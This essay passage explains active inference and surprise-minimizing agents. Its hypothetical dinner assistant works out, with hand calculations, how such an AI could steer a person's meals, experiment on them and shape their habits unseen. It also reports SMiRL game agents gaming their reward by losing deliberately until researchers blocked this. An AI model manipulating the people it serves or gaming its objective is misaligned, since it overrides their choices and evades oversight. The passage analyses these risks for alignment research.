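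Klein, and later Sun and Firestone, ask why the agent doesn't simply change its prediction. A thirsty person who expects to drink could remove the error by ceasing to expect it, which may be easier than finding water. To rule this out, the theory needs predictions that evidence cannot revise. But someone who is fasting, or who learns that the water is contaminated, does stop expecting to drink when thirsty. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, summarize Klein's dilemma by saying that predictions must resist revision to explain action but allow it to explain how people learn what is worth doing. Adding an exception for every possible circumstance would make the predictions impossibly complicated. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), calls the purely predictive solutions "either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable".

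Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the agent's choice depends on precision, the confidence it places in a prediction. It acts on a confident prediction and revises a less confident one to fit the evidence. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the expectation of food. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths, and then finds that she isn't, lowers her expectation. On this account, an agent can learn when to act and when to revise, which somewhat weakens Klein's dilemma. But they don't show how a brain would learn the right precision in every case.

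Sun and Firestone also object to the word "optimistic". Most people would call a feast with friends an optimistic prediction, but a hermit would prefer a day of solitary meditation, so what counts as optimistic depends on what each person wants. The theory was supposed to replace desires with predictions, so in their view it can explain why people leave the dark room only "by smuggling in desires after all". They compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing.

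They also point out that people can predict one thing and try to bring about another. For example, someone going out for the evening might make the pessimistic prediction that she will drink too much, and ask her friends to watch her. If predictions fulfil themselves through action, hers should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should encourage her.

Junker and colleagues think that both sides of this dispute have conflated two theories. In one, optimistic predictions alone drive the agent's behavior. In the other, which uses expected free energy, the agent holds beliefs about what will happen and separately scores plans by how well they lead to preferred outcomes. An agent of this second type can believe it is in one situation while preferring another, so it has something very like desires.

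This is a serious concession for a theory that was supposed to do without desires. It is much less of a problem for an engineer, who has to give a machine its goals somehow. Keeping preferences separate from forecasts is also useful in practice, because an assistant with a distribution for each can foresee that the person will skip dinner and try to prevent it. If one distribution served both purposes, the forecast could lead the assistant to make the person skip dinner.

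### Leaving the room and changing the world

The reply from expectations explains why an agent that doesn't expect darkness leaves the dark room, but not what it does afterwards. It may adapt its expectations to the world outside or change the world to match them. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) reviews a textbook of the same name and sides with it against the dark room objection, arguing that human models include a preference for light. He quotes the textbook's account of action as "changing the world to fit the model" and illustrates it with opening a window in a warm room.

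*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* states that, in general, agents with prior preferences and a suitable model "will, in acting, obtain the sensory evidence they expect", and its next sentence presents the dark room problem as solved. This mechanism is unobjectionable when the agent only changes a window. It is worrying when an assistant's sensory evidence is another person's dinner, because the assistant could get the evidence it expects by influencing what that person eats.

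Precision doesn't guarantee that an assistant will adapt to the person. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that an agent's confidence in an expected state depends partly on whether its own actions can bring that state about. An assistant that can only make suggestions might soon learn that it cannot keep the person on dish A, and then revise its expectation, like the child who turned out to be bad at maths. If it also did the shopping and wrote the menu, it could reasonably be more confident of getting A. On this account, an assistant with more control over a household has more reason to keep its expectations rather than adapt them.

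### Curiosity over a long horizon

The second reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent trying to minimize surprise over a long period has to learn how the world works, which it cannot do in a dark room. It will therefore accept more prediction error now to have less later. Expected free energy represents this trade-off through epistemic value.

This answers the Homeostatic Room better than an appeal to bodily needs does, since an occupant with every need met may still not know what is outside. Sun and Firestone object that almost any behaviour will fit if nobody specifies whether an agent minimizes surprise over a day, a lifetime or the history of its species. They also list activities that teach people little. People replay a favourite song and reread poems they know, and a dying patient may finally take a long-planned trip, with little time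 left to use better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models and don't think it has to explain everything directly.

The two sides also disagree about where curiosity comes from. Seth and colleagues write that the epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". Yet three of the four, including Millidge, also wrote the 2020 paper in which they found that the natural extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) states the argument that free-energy minimizers must minimize expected free energy because the future is uncertain, and labels it a "disproven conclusion". The reply therefore works for an agent whose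 designer chose expected free energy, but not for every surprise minimizer.

Animals do seem to value information for its own sake. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two delayed rewards, one of which comes with a signal that reveals the reward during the wait. The signal changes neither the reward nor the delay. Pigeons still tended to prefer an option worth two pellets with the signal to a guaranteed three without it. Researchers have found similar preferences in starlings, rats, monkeys and humans. The results fit an agent that values information in addition to reward, although Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may simply enjoy anticipating the food.

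### How exploration fades in simulations

Simulations in the same paper show how long such curiosity lasts. The agent is a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. The left arm always holds a small reward, and the right arm holds either a large reward or nothing. The rat begins with a very weak belief that the two outcomes on the right are equally likely, and it can improve this belief only by going there.

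Schwartenbeck and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments of 32 trials each, with the true chance of the large reward set at 50%. The rat strongly preferred the risky arm at first, then became steadily less likely to choose it as it grew surer of the odds. In one example run, it switched to the safe arm after the tenth trial. When the true chance was 75%, the rat learned this in about as many trials and mostly kept to the risky arm. A rat that placed no value on information and chose with little randomness never found out that the risky arm was better.

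*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) reports related behaviour in a simulated rat that has never seen its maze. The rat avoids places it has already visited and so covers the maze almost optimally. The exploration disappears when the simulation uses a score with no novelty term instead of expected free energy.

In these examples the rat learns fixed facts about the maze, so there is less to discover on each trial, whereas a person's mood can change every day. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated something similar by giving the risky arm a 75% chance of reward in one context and 25% in the other, and adding a cue that shows which context applies. They again ran 1,000 experiments. When the context changed at random from trial to trial, the rat checked the cue first on nearly 100% of trials throughout. When the context stayed the same, checking dropped sharply once the rat was confident which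 context it was in. In one such run, the rat stopped checking after about a third of the trials and went straight to the risky arm.

Curiosity can therefore persist if the hidden cause keeps changing. But the rat uses what it learns to get what it prefers. When the context was random, it went to the cue first and entered the risky arm only if the cue indicated good odds. An assistant that behaved like this would check the person's mood every morning for years, then use what it learned to decide about dinner according to its own preferences.

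### The assistant that already knows the mood

In the two-dish example, the assistant left the person alone when it expected the order to reveal a hidden mood. Suppose it can now read the mood at breakfast, and the mood fully determines what the person will choose. The assistant's preference is still 70% for A and 30% for B, and the calculation assumes that this preference is fixed for each day, whatever the mood. Such agents are commonly set up this way. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) describes the agent's goals as fixed beliefs that don't depend on sensory input.

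Once the assistant knows the mood, the order has no epistemic value. On a low-mood day, the assistant knows that the person will choose B. Leaving them alone carries a penalty of 1.20 nats, compared with 0.36 for steering them to A. On any other day the person chooses A anyway, so the two plans have the same penalty.

The change is gradual if the breakfast clue is imperfect. The table gives the scores for different levels of the assistant's confidence that this will be a B evening. As before, these are hand calculations, only the dish counts as an observation, and the order reveals whatever the assistant still doesn't know about the mood.

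| Probability of B, before dinner | Average cost of leaving alone | Epistemic value | Expected free energy of leaving alone | Expected free energy of steering to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Steering becomes the better plan when the assistant thinks the probability that the person will order B is above about 71%. Below that, the assistant either thinks B fairly unlikely or is unsure enough to find the order informative. Above it, the assistant expects a dish it disfavours and has little left to learn from the order. Knowing the person better therefore removes the protection that curiosity gives against steering on the days when the person wants B, even though it might seem a harmless way to reduce prediction error.

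Over many evenings, both the assistant that always knows the mood and the one that finds the person random gain an average of 0.25 nats an evening from steering, but the first only has to steer on three evenings in ten. If it chooses between the plans with probabilities proportional to e^(−G), it steers on 70% of B evenings.

The assistant would also look for the clue at breakfast rather than avoid it to keep dinner interesting. If it has no preference about what it sees in the person's face, looking in the morning subtracts 0.61 nats of epistemic value from its score, and dinner adds 0.36 if it steers on B days. The total is −0.25, compared with 0 for waiting until the order reveals the mood, and the lower score is better. The rat that visits the cue before choosing an arm does the same thing.

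All this depends on the preference being fixed. A designer could instead make it follow the person's mood, giving B a probability of 99% on low-mood days and A a probability of 99% on other days. The penalty for leaving the person alone would then be 0.01 nats every evening, and the penalty for steering them to A on a low-mood evening would be 4.6 nats. This protection doesn't depend on curiosity, so it remains when the assistant has nothing left to learn. However, the model must include the right variable, and mood would be the wrong one for the nurse on rotating shifts.

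### Learning by experiment, and noise that teaches nothing

While it lasts, curiosity can lead the assistant to harm the person. Epistemic value doesn't depend on how the agent gets an observation. The assistant can watch the person, or it can interfere and see what happens. In the mazes, the rat has to enter the risky arm to learn what it holds, which harms nobody. Neither *Sophisticated Inference* nor the 2019 simulations include a person the agent could experiment on, so the following case is an inference from the formula.

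Suppose the mood is hidden again, so that leaving the person alone scores 0 and steering scores 0.36, where lower is better. The assistant is also uncertain how the person would react if B were missing from the menu. It considers them equally likely to be the sort who shrugs or the sort who complains, and a single trial would show which. That information is worth 0.69 nats. If the designer has given the assistant no preference between the two reactions, steering now beats leaving the person alone by 0.34 nats, so the assistant takes B off the menu purely to find out. Repeating the experiment would provide no more information, but a person has many other reactions that an assistant might not yet know.

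A preference can prevent this too. If the assistant gives 99% probability to the person not complaining, a 50% risk of a complaint counts about 2.3 nats against the experiment, which outweighs the information it would gain. So an assistant that is curious about people also needs some concern for how they feel about being studied, because curiosity doesn't include it.

Variation that teaches the agent nothing has no epistemic value, like the choices that the dinner assistant treats as noise. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe a rat in the same situation, already certain that the risky arm gives a reward half the time. They call this "certain ambiguity" and describe it as aversive. They also tested a rat that was curious about hidden states but not about the odds. It always took the safe arm, even when the risky arm would have given a reward 85% of the time. An assistant with the same limited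 curiosity could begin steering a new person before it had learned anything about their habits.

The maze is not a clean test of aversion to noise, however. The simulation gives the small reward a value of 2, the large reward 4 and an empty arm −2. At even odds the risky arm is worth only 1 on average, so an agent with no dislike of noise would also choose the safe one. With a 75% chance of the large reward, the risky arm is worth 2.5, and the rat accepts the noise for the large reward. This tolerance may not extend to a person whose choices the assistant cannot explain. The rat cannot make the risky arm yield the large reward every time, but the dinner assistant controls the menu, so it can get its favoured outcome without the noise.

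## Simulated agents that make their surroundings more stable

Researchers have built agents that, like the dinner assistant, can change their surroundings, and have trained some of them only to reduce surprise. Almost all of these agents operate in video games or on small grids, among falling blocks and simulated enemies. Several made their surroundings more orderly, and how they did it is relevant to what a similar agent might do around people.

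### A reward for familiar states

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. A SMiRL agent's reward depends on how familiar the current state of the game is, given what the agent has seen so far, and it gets no reward for winning.

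Each attempt at the game, called an episode, begins with an empty record. After every action the agent reaches a new state s, and the program calculates the reward

r = ln p(s)

where p is a probability model fitted to the states from earlier in the episode. The reward is the surprisal with its sign reversed. The program then adds the new state to the record, refits the model and passes the result back to the agent. The agent chooses its next action from the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far. Over many episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts these choices to increase the total reward.

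In Tetris, the model sets the probability that each square is filled to the share of past boards on which that square was filled. A square that was filled on one board in ten adds 0.11 nats of surprise when it is empty and 2.3 when it is filled. A player who keeps clearing rows leaves most squares empty most of the time, so each new board looks much like the previous ones.

The agent needs the model as an input because the same board can be familiar at one point in an episode and unfamiliar at another. Otherwise, the reward would change for reasons the agent could not observe. The agent can also learn to enter unfamiliar states if they will become familiar later. Berseth and colleagues show this with a cartoon of a robot standing outside in changing weather. If the robot builds a shelter, it first sees an unfamiliar interior and receives little reward. But the interior stays the same, so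 the model soon assigns it a high probability and the reward rises. The cartoon illustrates what the objective favours, but none of their experiments includes a robot that builds anything.

Unlike the active inference agents discussed so far, a SMiRL agent normally has no fixed preference from its designer. Suppose the dinner assistant worked this way and the person had chosen dish A on seven of the first ten evenings. Another A would have a surprisal of 0.36 nats and a B would have 1.20, the same as under the fixed 70–30 preference. After ten more evenings of A, A makes up 85% of the record, and the surprisals are 0.16 and 1.90. Each evening that the assistant steers the person to A therefore makes further steering more rewarding. If the person had instead chosen B on seven of the first ten evenings, the assistant would have had the same reason to steer them to B.

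### What the agents did

Berseth and colleagues tested the method mainly in what they call unstable environments, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. They compared it with two methods that reward novelty and with agents trained on the real goal of each task. The agents that used the method became steadier in several ways.

| Environment | What the SMiRL agent did | How it gained stability |
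|---|---|---|
| Tetris, on a board of 4 by 10 squares | Cleared rows | Altered the world |
| Doom, with enemies throwing fireballs | Dodged the fireballs and shot enemies | Shielded itself and altered the world |
| Haunted House, a grid with pursuers | Found a door to a room that the pursuers cannot enter | Sought a calm place |
| Simulated humanoid at a cliff edge | Braced itself against the ground | Steadied its own body |
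| Simulated humanoid on a pedestal, with objects thrown at it | Kept its balance | Steadied its own body |
| Assault, an Atari game | Hid on the left and shot ships | Sought a calm place and altered the world |
| Carnival, an Atari game | Reduced the number of moving objects | Altered the world |

In Tetris, the SMiRL agent stopped losing and played as well as an agent trained on the game's real goal. The novelty seekers built more and more distinct patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. Compared with a random player, the SMiRL agent lowered the estimated entropy of its states by 11.9 in Tetris and by 7.3 and 43.1 in two versions of Doom. The novelty seeker in this comparison changed it by at most 1.5 in any of the three. But in the Atari game River Raid, the SMiRL agent failed at its own objective and ended with an entropy 5.8 higher than the random player's.

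The haunted house tests the idea behind the shelter. The doors are in different places each time, so looking for them exposes the agent to more surprise at first. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it searched for the doors and later experienced much less surprise. The bonus helped the agent find a more stable place without weakening its preference for stability.

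The agents also found an easier way to keep their observations familiar, which was to lose quickly, and Berseth and colleagues had to block it. In Doom, agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible because the next one returned them to a similar starting state, so the researchers turned on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by quickly piling the pieces into one tower and losing. The researchers made the episode and its record continue after a lost game, so the agent had to learn to clear rows. These early exits resemble the behavior described in the dark room objection. The agents' impressive play therefore depended partly on the researchers removing an option that satisfied the objective but defeated the purpose of the game.

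When the agents played well, their stability mostly did no harm that could be measured in the games. The disturbances were falling blocks, enemies and loss of balance, so rewarding stability favoured similar actions to rewarding wins. Berseth and colleagues chose their main environments for this kind of instability and expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games. The objective does not distinguish between an enemy and anything else that moves unpredictably. A child playing in the room, for example, would also raise the entropy of what a household robot sees.

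The choice of observations matters just as much. For example, the humanoid's model covered its joint rotations and the speed of its limbs, and the Tetris model covered the squares of the board. Berseth and colleagues note that adding or removing a type of observation can strongly change what the agent does, and they suggest that designers could specify tasks this way. But an agent has no reason to avoid effects on other people that its observations leave out. If the dinner assistant records which dish the person ordered but not how much of it they ate, someone who orders dish A every evening, is unhappy with it and eats only a little looks perfectly stable.

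Designers can also influence what counts as familiar. In another experiment, Berseth and colleagues started the record with a picture of the Tetris board they wanted, either a box or a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged blocks to resemble it. The record then works like a prior preference. If a company started an assistant's record with evenings from other households, the assistant would have some reason to make a new household's evenings resemble those.

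### Why neither order nor novelty works everywhere

An agent that only minimizes surprise does badly when its environment is already calm. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares such an agent with one rewarded for surprise in two simple worlds. In the first, the task is to find the exit of a maze where nothing else moves. The surprise minimizer learned to stand still, while the surprise maximizer explored the maze and found the exit. In the second, the task is to catch butterflies that fly about at random. The surprise minimizer caught them because each catch left fewer ways for the scene to vary. The surprise maximizer kept the scene varied by avoiding them, so it failed the task.

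Hugessen and colleagues therefore designed an agent that chooses between the two objectives. Before training, they measure the entropy H of the states that a randomly acting agent visits. At the start of each episode, the program chooses whether to reward low or high surprise. At the end, it gives that choice a score:

|H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

The program keeps an average score for each objective and usually chooses the one with the higher average, but it sometimes tries the other in case its average is misleading. This is a standard approach to what statisticians call a bandit problem. The score is higher the more the agent's entropy differs from the random agent's, in either direction, because a large difference suggests that the agent controls how varied its surroundings are.

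The agent learned to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in Tetris, and it did well in both. On a large butterfly map it minimized surprise and removed more than half the butterflies by catching them. On a small map, where even a random agent catches most of them, both objectives changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the agent settled on avoiding butterflies. In further tests on the large map, the agent caught almost all the butterflies when there were very few and avoided them when there were very many.

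Controlling entropy did not always help an agent play well, either. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent scored close to an agent trained on the game's score. But in Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent that played for points had about the same entropy as a random one, so entropy was of little use as a guide to playing well. In the full version of Freeway, the surprise minimizer scored no points.

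Switching objectives helps the agent find something it can control, but if its surroundings are a person, the score would lead it to impose a routine on someone with varied habits and disrupt the routine of someone with settled ones. A hand calculation illustrates this, assuming that a random assistant leaves the person's habits unchanged and a trained one can change them completely. A person who chooses A on 70% of evenings has an entropy of 0.61 nats. Steering them to A every evening lowers it by 100%, while making their choices as random as a coin toss raises it by only 13%, so the assistant would steer them to A. A person who chooses A on 95% of evenings has an entropy of 0.20 nats. Making their choices random raises it by about 250%, so the assistant would disrupt their routine. The two options tie for someone who chooses A on about 89% of evenings.

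### Later tests of the method

Several later projects use surprise minimization as one part of a larger reward, which might make agents more careful. Berseth and colleagues had suggested that it could discourage unusual behaviour that a designer didn't intend. This resembles Wen's argument that active inference agents would be naturally cautious. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Of Mice and Machines*.

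Han and colleagues compared simulated agents with eight real mice in an arena where a robot played the predator. The mice had to reach water while the robot chased them and blew puffs of air at them if it got close. The mice succeeded in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%. About 70% of the mice's paths followed walls, and the mice often waited near the entrance, while the agents never followed walls and ran straight for the goal. When the researchers added a SMiRL-style reward, the agents' main route hardly changed and they did not become noticeably more cautious.

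This is only an indirect test of SMiRL, because Han and colleagues penalized their model's prediction error instead of fitting a density to past states. The formula they print also has the opposite sign to the one in the original method, although they describe it as a penalty on unlikely states. The result does fit a general weakness in the argument for caution, since a predator can be dangerous without being surprising. Two other changes did bring the agents closer to mice. During training, the researchers multiplied the penalty for bad encounters by 200, and they penalized actions whose value the agent was unsure of. Together these changes raised the overlap between the places that agents and mice visited from 20.9% to 86.1%.

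An application to electricity comes closer to affecting people. Transactive control uses prices or similar signals to influence when people and machines use energy. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes simulations in which a small SMiRL reward was added to the usual energy reward. Energy use became more consistent than with the same learning algorithm alone. Steady demand is useful to whoever runs a grid, but its effect on households depends on how they achieve it, which the consistency of their energy use doesn't show. They may not mind running a dishwasher at night, but cooking at a different time might be a nuisance.

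Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, want to replace both SMiRL and the switching agent. They object that SMiRL suits only unstable environments, and that switching objectives changes what the reward means while the agent is still learning. They propose a single score:

information gain − λ × expected entropy of the next state

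The information gain is the novelty term from expected free energy. The entropy term covers the variation that would remain even if the agent knew perfectly how the world works, and λ sets the weight of this term. In unfamiliar places, the agent explores because it has much to learn. Once it has learned what it can, the information gain falls to zero and the agent prefers actions with more certain results. Furutanpey and Dustdar focus on the theory, test the method on small versions of the maze and butterfly worlds, and leave a detailed comparison with other methods to later work.

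In the dinner example, this score has the same problem with noise as expected free energy. If the assistant has learned that the person chooses A 70% of the time, but can see nothing that explains when they choose otherwise, leaving them alone carries a penalty of 0.61λ and steering carries none. Any positive λ then favours steering. If the assistant can see the person's mood, and mood fully determines the dish, neither option carries a penalty at dinner. The assistant with a fixed preference for A did worse in this case because it steered the person on low-mood days. Removing fixed preferences therefore protects the person when the assistant can fully predict their choices, but not when those choices still look random to it.

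### An environment that adapts to the agent

The agents described so far learn in a world whose rules stay the same. In niche construction, organisms also change their surroundings. Earthworms, for example, alter the structure and chemistry of the soil and then live in the altered soil. People who cut across a park flatten the grass, and the resulting "desire path" attracts more people.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a simulation of such a path. An active inference agent starts in one corner of an 8 by 8 grid and prefers to reach another corner without stepping on closed squares. It can see only whether its current square is open or closed, and it plans one move ahead. It counts how often it has found each square open and how often closed. The environment has its own counts for each square, which determine the actual probability that the square is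 open. Each time the agent visits a square, the environment's "open" count for that square goes up by one.

The environment "learns" about the agent only in the sense that each visit to a square adds 1 to that square's count for open. A square that starts with a count of 1 for closed and almost 0 for open will be open about half the time after one visit and about 80% of the time after four. If the count for closed starts at 16, four visits raise the chance only to 20%. The researchers varied the starting counts for both the agent and the environment. Large counts make an agent slow to update its beliefs and an environment slow to change its layout.

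| | Environment that changes easily | Environment that barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that learns quickly | Its visits open a shortcut, but it may not return to squares it once found closed | It learns the existing open path and keeps to it |
| Agent that learns slowly | It repeats the direct route until the route opens | It keeps meeting closed squares and stays mildly surprised |

The fast learner in the environment that barely changed had the lowest free energy. A fast learner in an easily changed environment kept altering what it was trying to predict, so it continued to expect some surprise. In this simulation, adapting to the surroundings worked better than changing them. That may not hold for an agent that knows it can change its surroundings. The researchers withheld this knowledge to see whether a path would emerge from exploration and a preference for the goal, without any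 plan to make one.

The paper also plots how the agent's beliefs and the environment's layout change over time, using two dimensions that capture 98% of the variation. Each is plotted as its distance from its own final state, so both end at zero whether or not they came to match. The directions they took are more informative. Agent and environment moved in a common direction when both changed easily, but not when the agent was slow to learn. Free energy also levelled off over repeated trials, which suggests that the pair had settled into a stable pattern.

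Nobody else uses the grid, so the new path can't help or harm anyone. In a real park, it might save other walkers time and annoy the gardener. It is more worrying that the agent makes the path without intending to or knowing it has. An assistant could shape a person's habits in the same way, by offering A because the person often eats it, while the person eats A more often because the assistant offers it. Someone inspecting the assistant for a plan to manipulate the person would not find one.

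The paper briefly discusses environments made up of other agents, and suggests that a stubborn agent would force more flexible ones to adapt to it. The simulation doesn't test this. If the suggestion is right, the slower learner has more influence over a shared routine, and a household assistant that receives few updates could be more stubborn than the people it serves.

### When the surroundings are other agents

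*Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (Hartwig and Peters, 2021) gives an example with two agents, a single decision and no learning. Each agent has two friendly actions and one hostile action, so there are nine possible outcomes. Each agent's prior preference gives most weight to being hostile while the other is friendly. An agent can choose any of the three actions or propose a binding contract that forbids either agent from being hostile.

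The agent calculates the risk of each option by assuming that its partner is equally likely to take any permitted action. When the preference for exploiting a friendly partner has a probability of 0.22, the contract has the lowest risk. At 0.24, the contract and the hostile action are tied, and at higher values the agent refuses to cooperate. Hartwig and Peters assume that the partner has the same preferences and would therefore probably agree to the contract too.

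A contract removes possible outcomes, which lowers the entropy of the outcomes an agent expects, and the risk term rewards that entropy. Hartwig and Peters argue that a contract is still worthwhile if it excludes something both likely and very unwelcome, but not if it excludes something moderately good. In a simpler case than theirs, suppose an agent expects three outcomes with equal probability, and its preferences give them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. A contract that excludes the last outcome reduces the risk from 0.91 nats to 0.01. If the preferences are 40%, 40% and 20%, the same contract raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.22.

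Hartwig and Peters conclude that surprise minimization gives explicit value to freedom of choice. Their score has no ambiguity term, so it rates variety higher than expected free energy does when an agent can't explain what it sees. But each agent values variety only in the outcomes it predicts and prefers for itself. The agreement comes from preferences Hartwig and Peters chose by hand, and a small change in those preferences is enough to prevent it.

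In the example, the added stability benefits both agents because they want the same things and both accept the rule. It may not benefit agents with different preferences. If one agent in the simpler case had the 1% preference and the other the 20% preference, the rule would lower the first agent's risk by 0.90 nats and raise the second's by 0.17. The second agent could refuse to sign a contract, but a person whose assistant does the shopping and writes the menu may never find out that the assistant is following such a rule.

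## Preferences for varied outcomes

The dinner assistant steers the person toward dish A because it prefers a guaranteed dish A to a free choice. A designer could try to fix this by making the assistant also prefer variety, but some forms of that preference would not protect the person from being steered.

### Four ways to write the preference

The simplest change is to replace the 70–30 preference with an even one. Each dish then scores 0.69 nats, as does any mixture of the two, so an even preference over single dinners amounts to indifference between the dishes. If the assistant's model treats the person's choice as noise, steering them and leaving them alone also both score 0.69, and anything else in the score can decide between the two. For example, if cooking only A saves a trip to the shops, and the designer has given saved effort even a small weight, the person gets A every night.

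A designer who wants variety over time can state the preference over long-run frequencies. Suppose she scores ten dinners together as separate draws from the 70–30 preference. If she keeps track of their order, the most probable sequence is ten A's, with a surprisal of 3.6 nats, against 6.1 for any particular sequence with three B's. If she scores only the number of B's, the most probable result is three, because 120 sequences contain exactly three B's. Its surprisal is 1.3 nats, while that of ten A's is still 3.6.

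The assistant now has a quota of three B's in ten dinners. If its model treats the person's choices as noise, letting the person choose gives an average prediction error of 1.8 nats over the ten dinners, because the number of B's will often differ from three. A fixed rota with three B's gives 1.3. The advantage of taking control has shrunk from 0.25 nats an evening to about 0.05, but control now includes serving B to someone who wants A. If the person has eaten B twice in nine evenings, the assistant reduces its error by 0.13 nats by serving B rather than A at the tenth dinner. The monthly totals would look like the person's own, although the assistant had picked the days.

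A preference can also depend on the person's mood, as in the remedy for the assistant that could read the mood at breakfast. Suppose the assistant expects the dish to match the mood with a probability of 0.95. On a day when the person wants B, leaving them alone gives a prediction error of 0.05 nats, and steering them to A gives 3.0. The assistant doesn't have to read the mood correctly. If it believes that the person will order whatever they are in the mood for, leaving them alone gives an error of 0.05 nats every evening. Steering them to A when it is 70% sure that they want A gives an average error of 0.93 nats.

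This version protects the person best of the four, but the protection depends on that belief. The relaxed-or-tense person orders B on only 55% of tense evenings. If the designer has entered B as the dish that matches tension, the penalty on a tense evening is 1.38 nats for leaving this person alone and 0.05 for steering them to B, so the assistant imposes the dish that its model assigns to their mood. To avoid this, the preference has to refer to what the person wants tonight, and the assistant may have no way to find that out except by letting them choose. The preference also doesn't protect the mood itself, because an assistant that could keep the person permanently in the mood for A would get a match every night.

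Finally, the designer can reward entropy directly by subtracting w × H(O) from the expected free energy, where w is a weight she chooses. If the model treats the person's choices as noise, leaving the person alone scores better than steering when w is above about 0.42. But the bonus depends only on how varied the dinners are, not on who chooses them. An assistant that picked the dish at random, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, would score as well as one that let the person choose. If w were above about 2.1, the assistant would score even better by tossing a coin, because the extra entropy would outweigh the penalty for serving B more often.

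### Entropy under constraints

The person whose dinner comes out of a hat has variety but no control over it. Empowerment is a measure that requires both. For an agent with possible actions A and later observations O, it is

max I(A; O) = max [H(O) − H(O | A)]

where I is the mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions. The entropy H(O) is high when many different things can happen. Subtracting H(O | A) removes the credit for variety that the agent's actions don't determine. A slot machine gives varied results, but a player who can only pull the lever has no empowerment over them.

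Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment belongs to a family of objectives in which an agent makes something as varied as possible while a constraint keeps it in order. Another member is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent values a long future full of different actions and situations for its own sake. Food and safety matter to it because a dead agent can't do anything. At each step it collects

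α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)

and it adds these amounts up over the future, with later ones discounted. The weights α and β set how much it values variety in what it does and in what happens next.

Active inference fits the pattern once the agent is also choosing how to spread its probability over plans. It then minimizes

E[G(π)] − H(π)

so it wants plans with a low expected free energy but also wants to keep several plans in play. This yields the e^(−G) rule for choosing between plans, under which the assistant that finds the person random leaves them a free choice on 44% of evenings, but only because the assistant varies its own plans.

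Kiefer's general picture is persuasive, but one of his derivations doesn't hold as written. To turn empowerment into a kind of free energy, he replaces the mutual information between plans and outcomes with the entropy of the plans minus the entropy of the outcomes given the plan, which can have a different value. If an agent has two equally likely plans that both always lead to dish A, Kiefer's expression gives 0.69 nats, but the mutual information is 0 because the choice of plan doesn't affect the outcome. His broader claim that these objectives all balance variety against some form of order doesn't depend on this step.

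He also has a good criticism of maximum occupancy. In the simulations that support it, a dead agent stays in one state, so death has zero entropy and the agent avoids it. Physically, though, death breaks down the boundary between a body and its surroundings and increases disorder. An agent that sought only entropy should find death attractive, unless its designers had already defined its boundary and made it count only its own range of actions.

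In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, the essay that contains the resource-grabbing predictor, Kiefer applies the same idea to life in general. He argues that entropy maximization itself drives living agents, while genes, habits and learned preferences constrain and channel it. He compares this to building a fire, where the builder arranges the kindling and logs but the burning comes from the fire. Kiefer thinks an agent with real motivation would have some uncertainty at the top of its model about both what will happen and what should happen, so it would not cling to any one goal. This uncertainty must also be physical. In his view, a program that simulates randomness doesn't qualify, because a digital computer has to suppress the fluctuations in its transistors to run the program.

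This is a philosophical argument without experiments, and Kiefer acknowledges that it secures little practical agreement. By his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Agreement on concrete values, he says, also depends on the agents being of comparable scale and on things like shared culture and a similar history of learning. An assistant without a fixed preference for dish A would have one less reason to steer the person, but it would still need some reason to care whether the person had a choice.

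### Whose variety counts

None of these objectives provides that reason by itself, because their entropies measure the variety of the agent's own actions, its own observations, or the states in its own model. Other people's lives count only so far as they affect these quantities, and the objective may favor making those lives less varied.

An assistant that maximizes its own empowerment can have the most empowerment when the person it helps stops making their own choices. For example, it might suggest either A or B for dinner each evening. If the person always eats what it suggests, its suggestions fully determine the outcome and its empowerment is 0.69 nats. If the person follows the suggestion nine times in ten, this falls to 0.37, and if they ignore it and eat what they like, it falls to 0.

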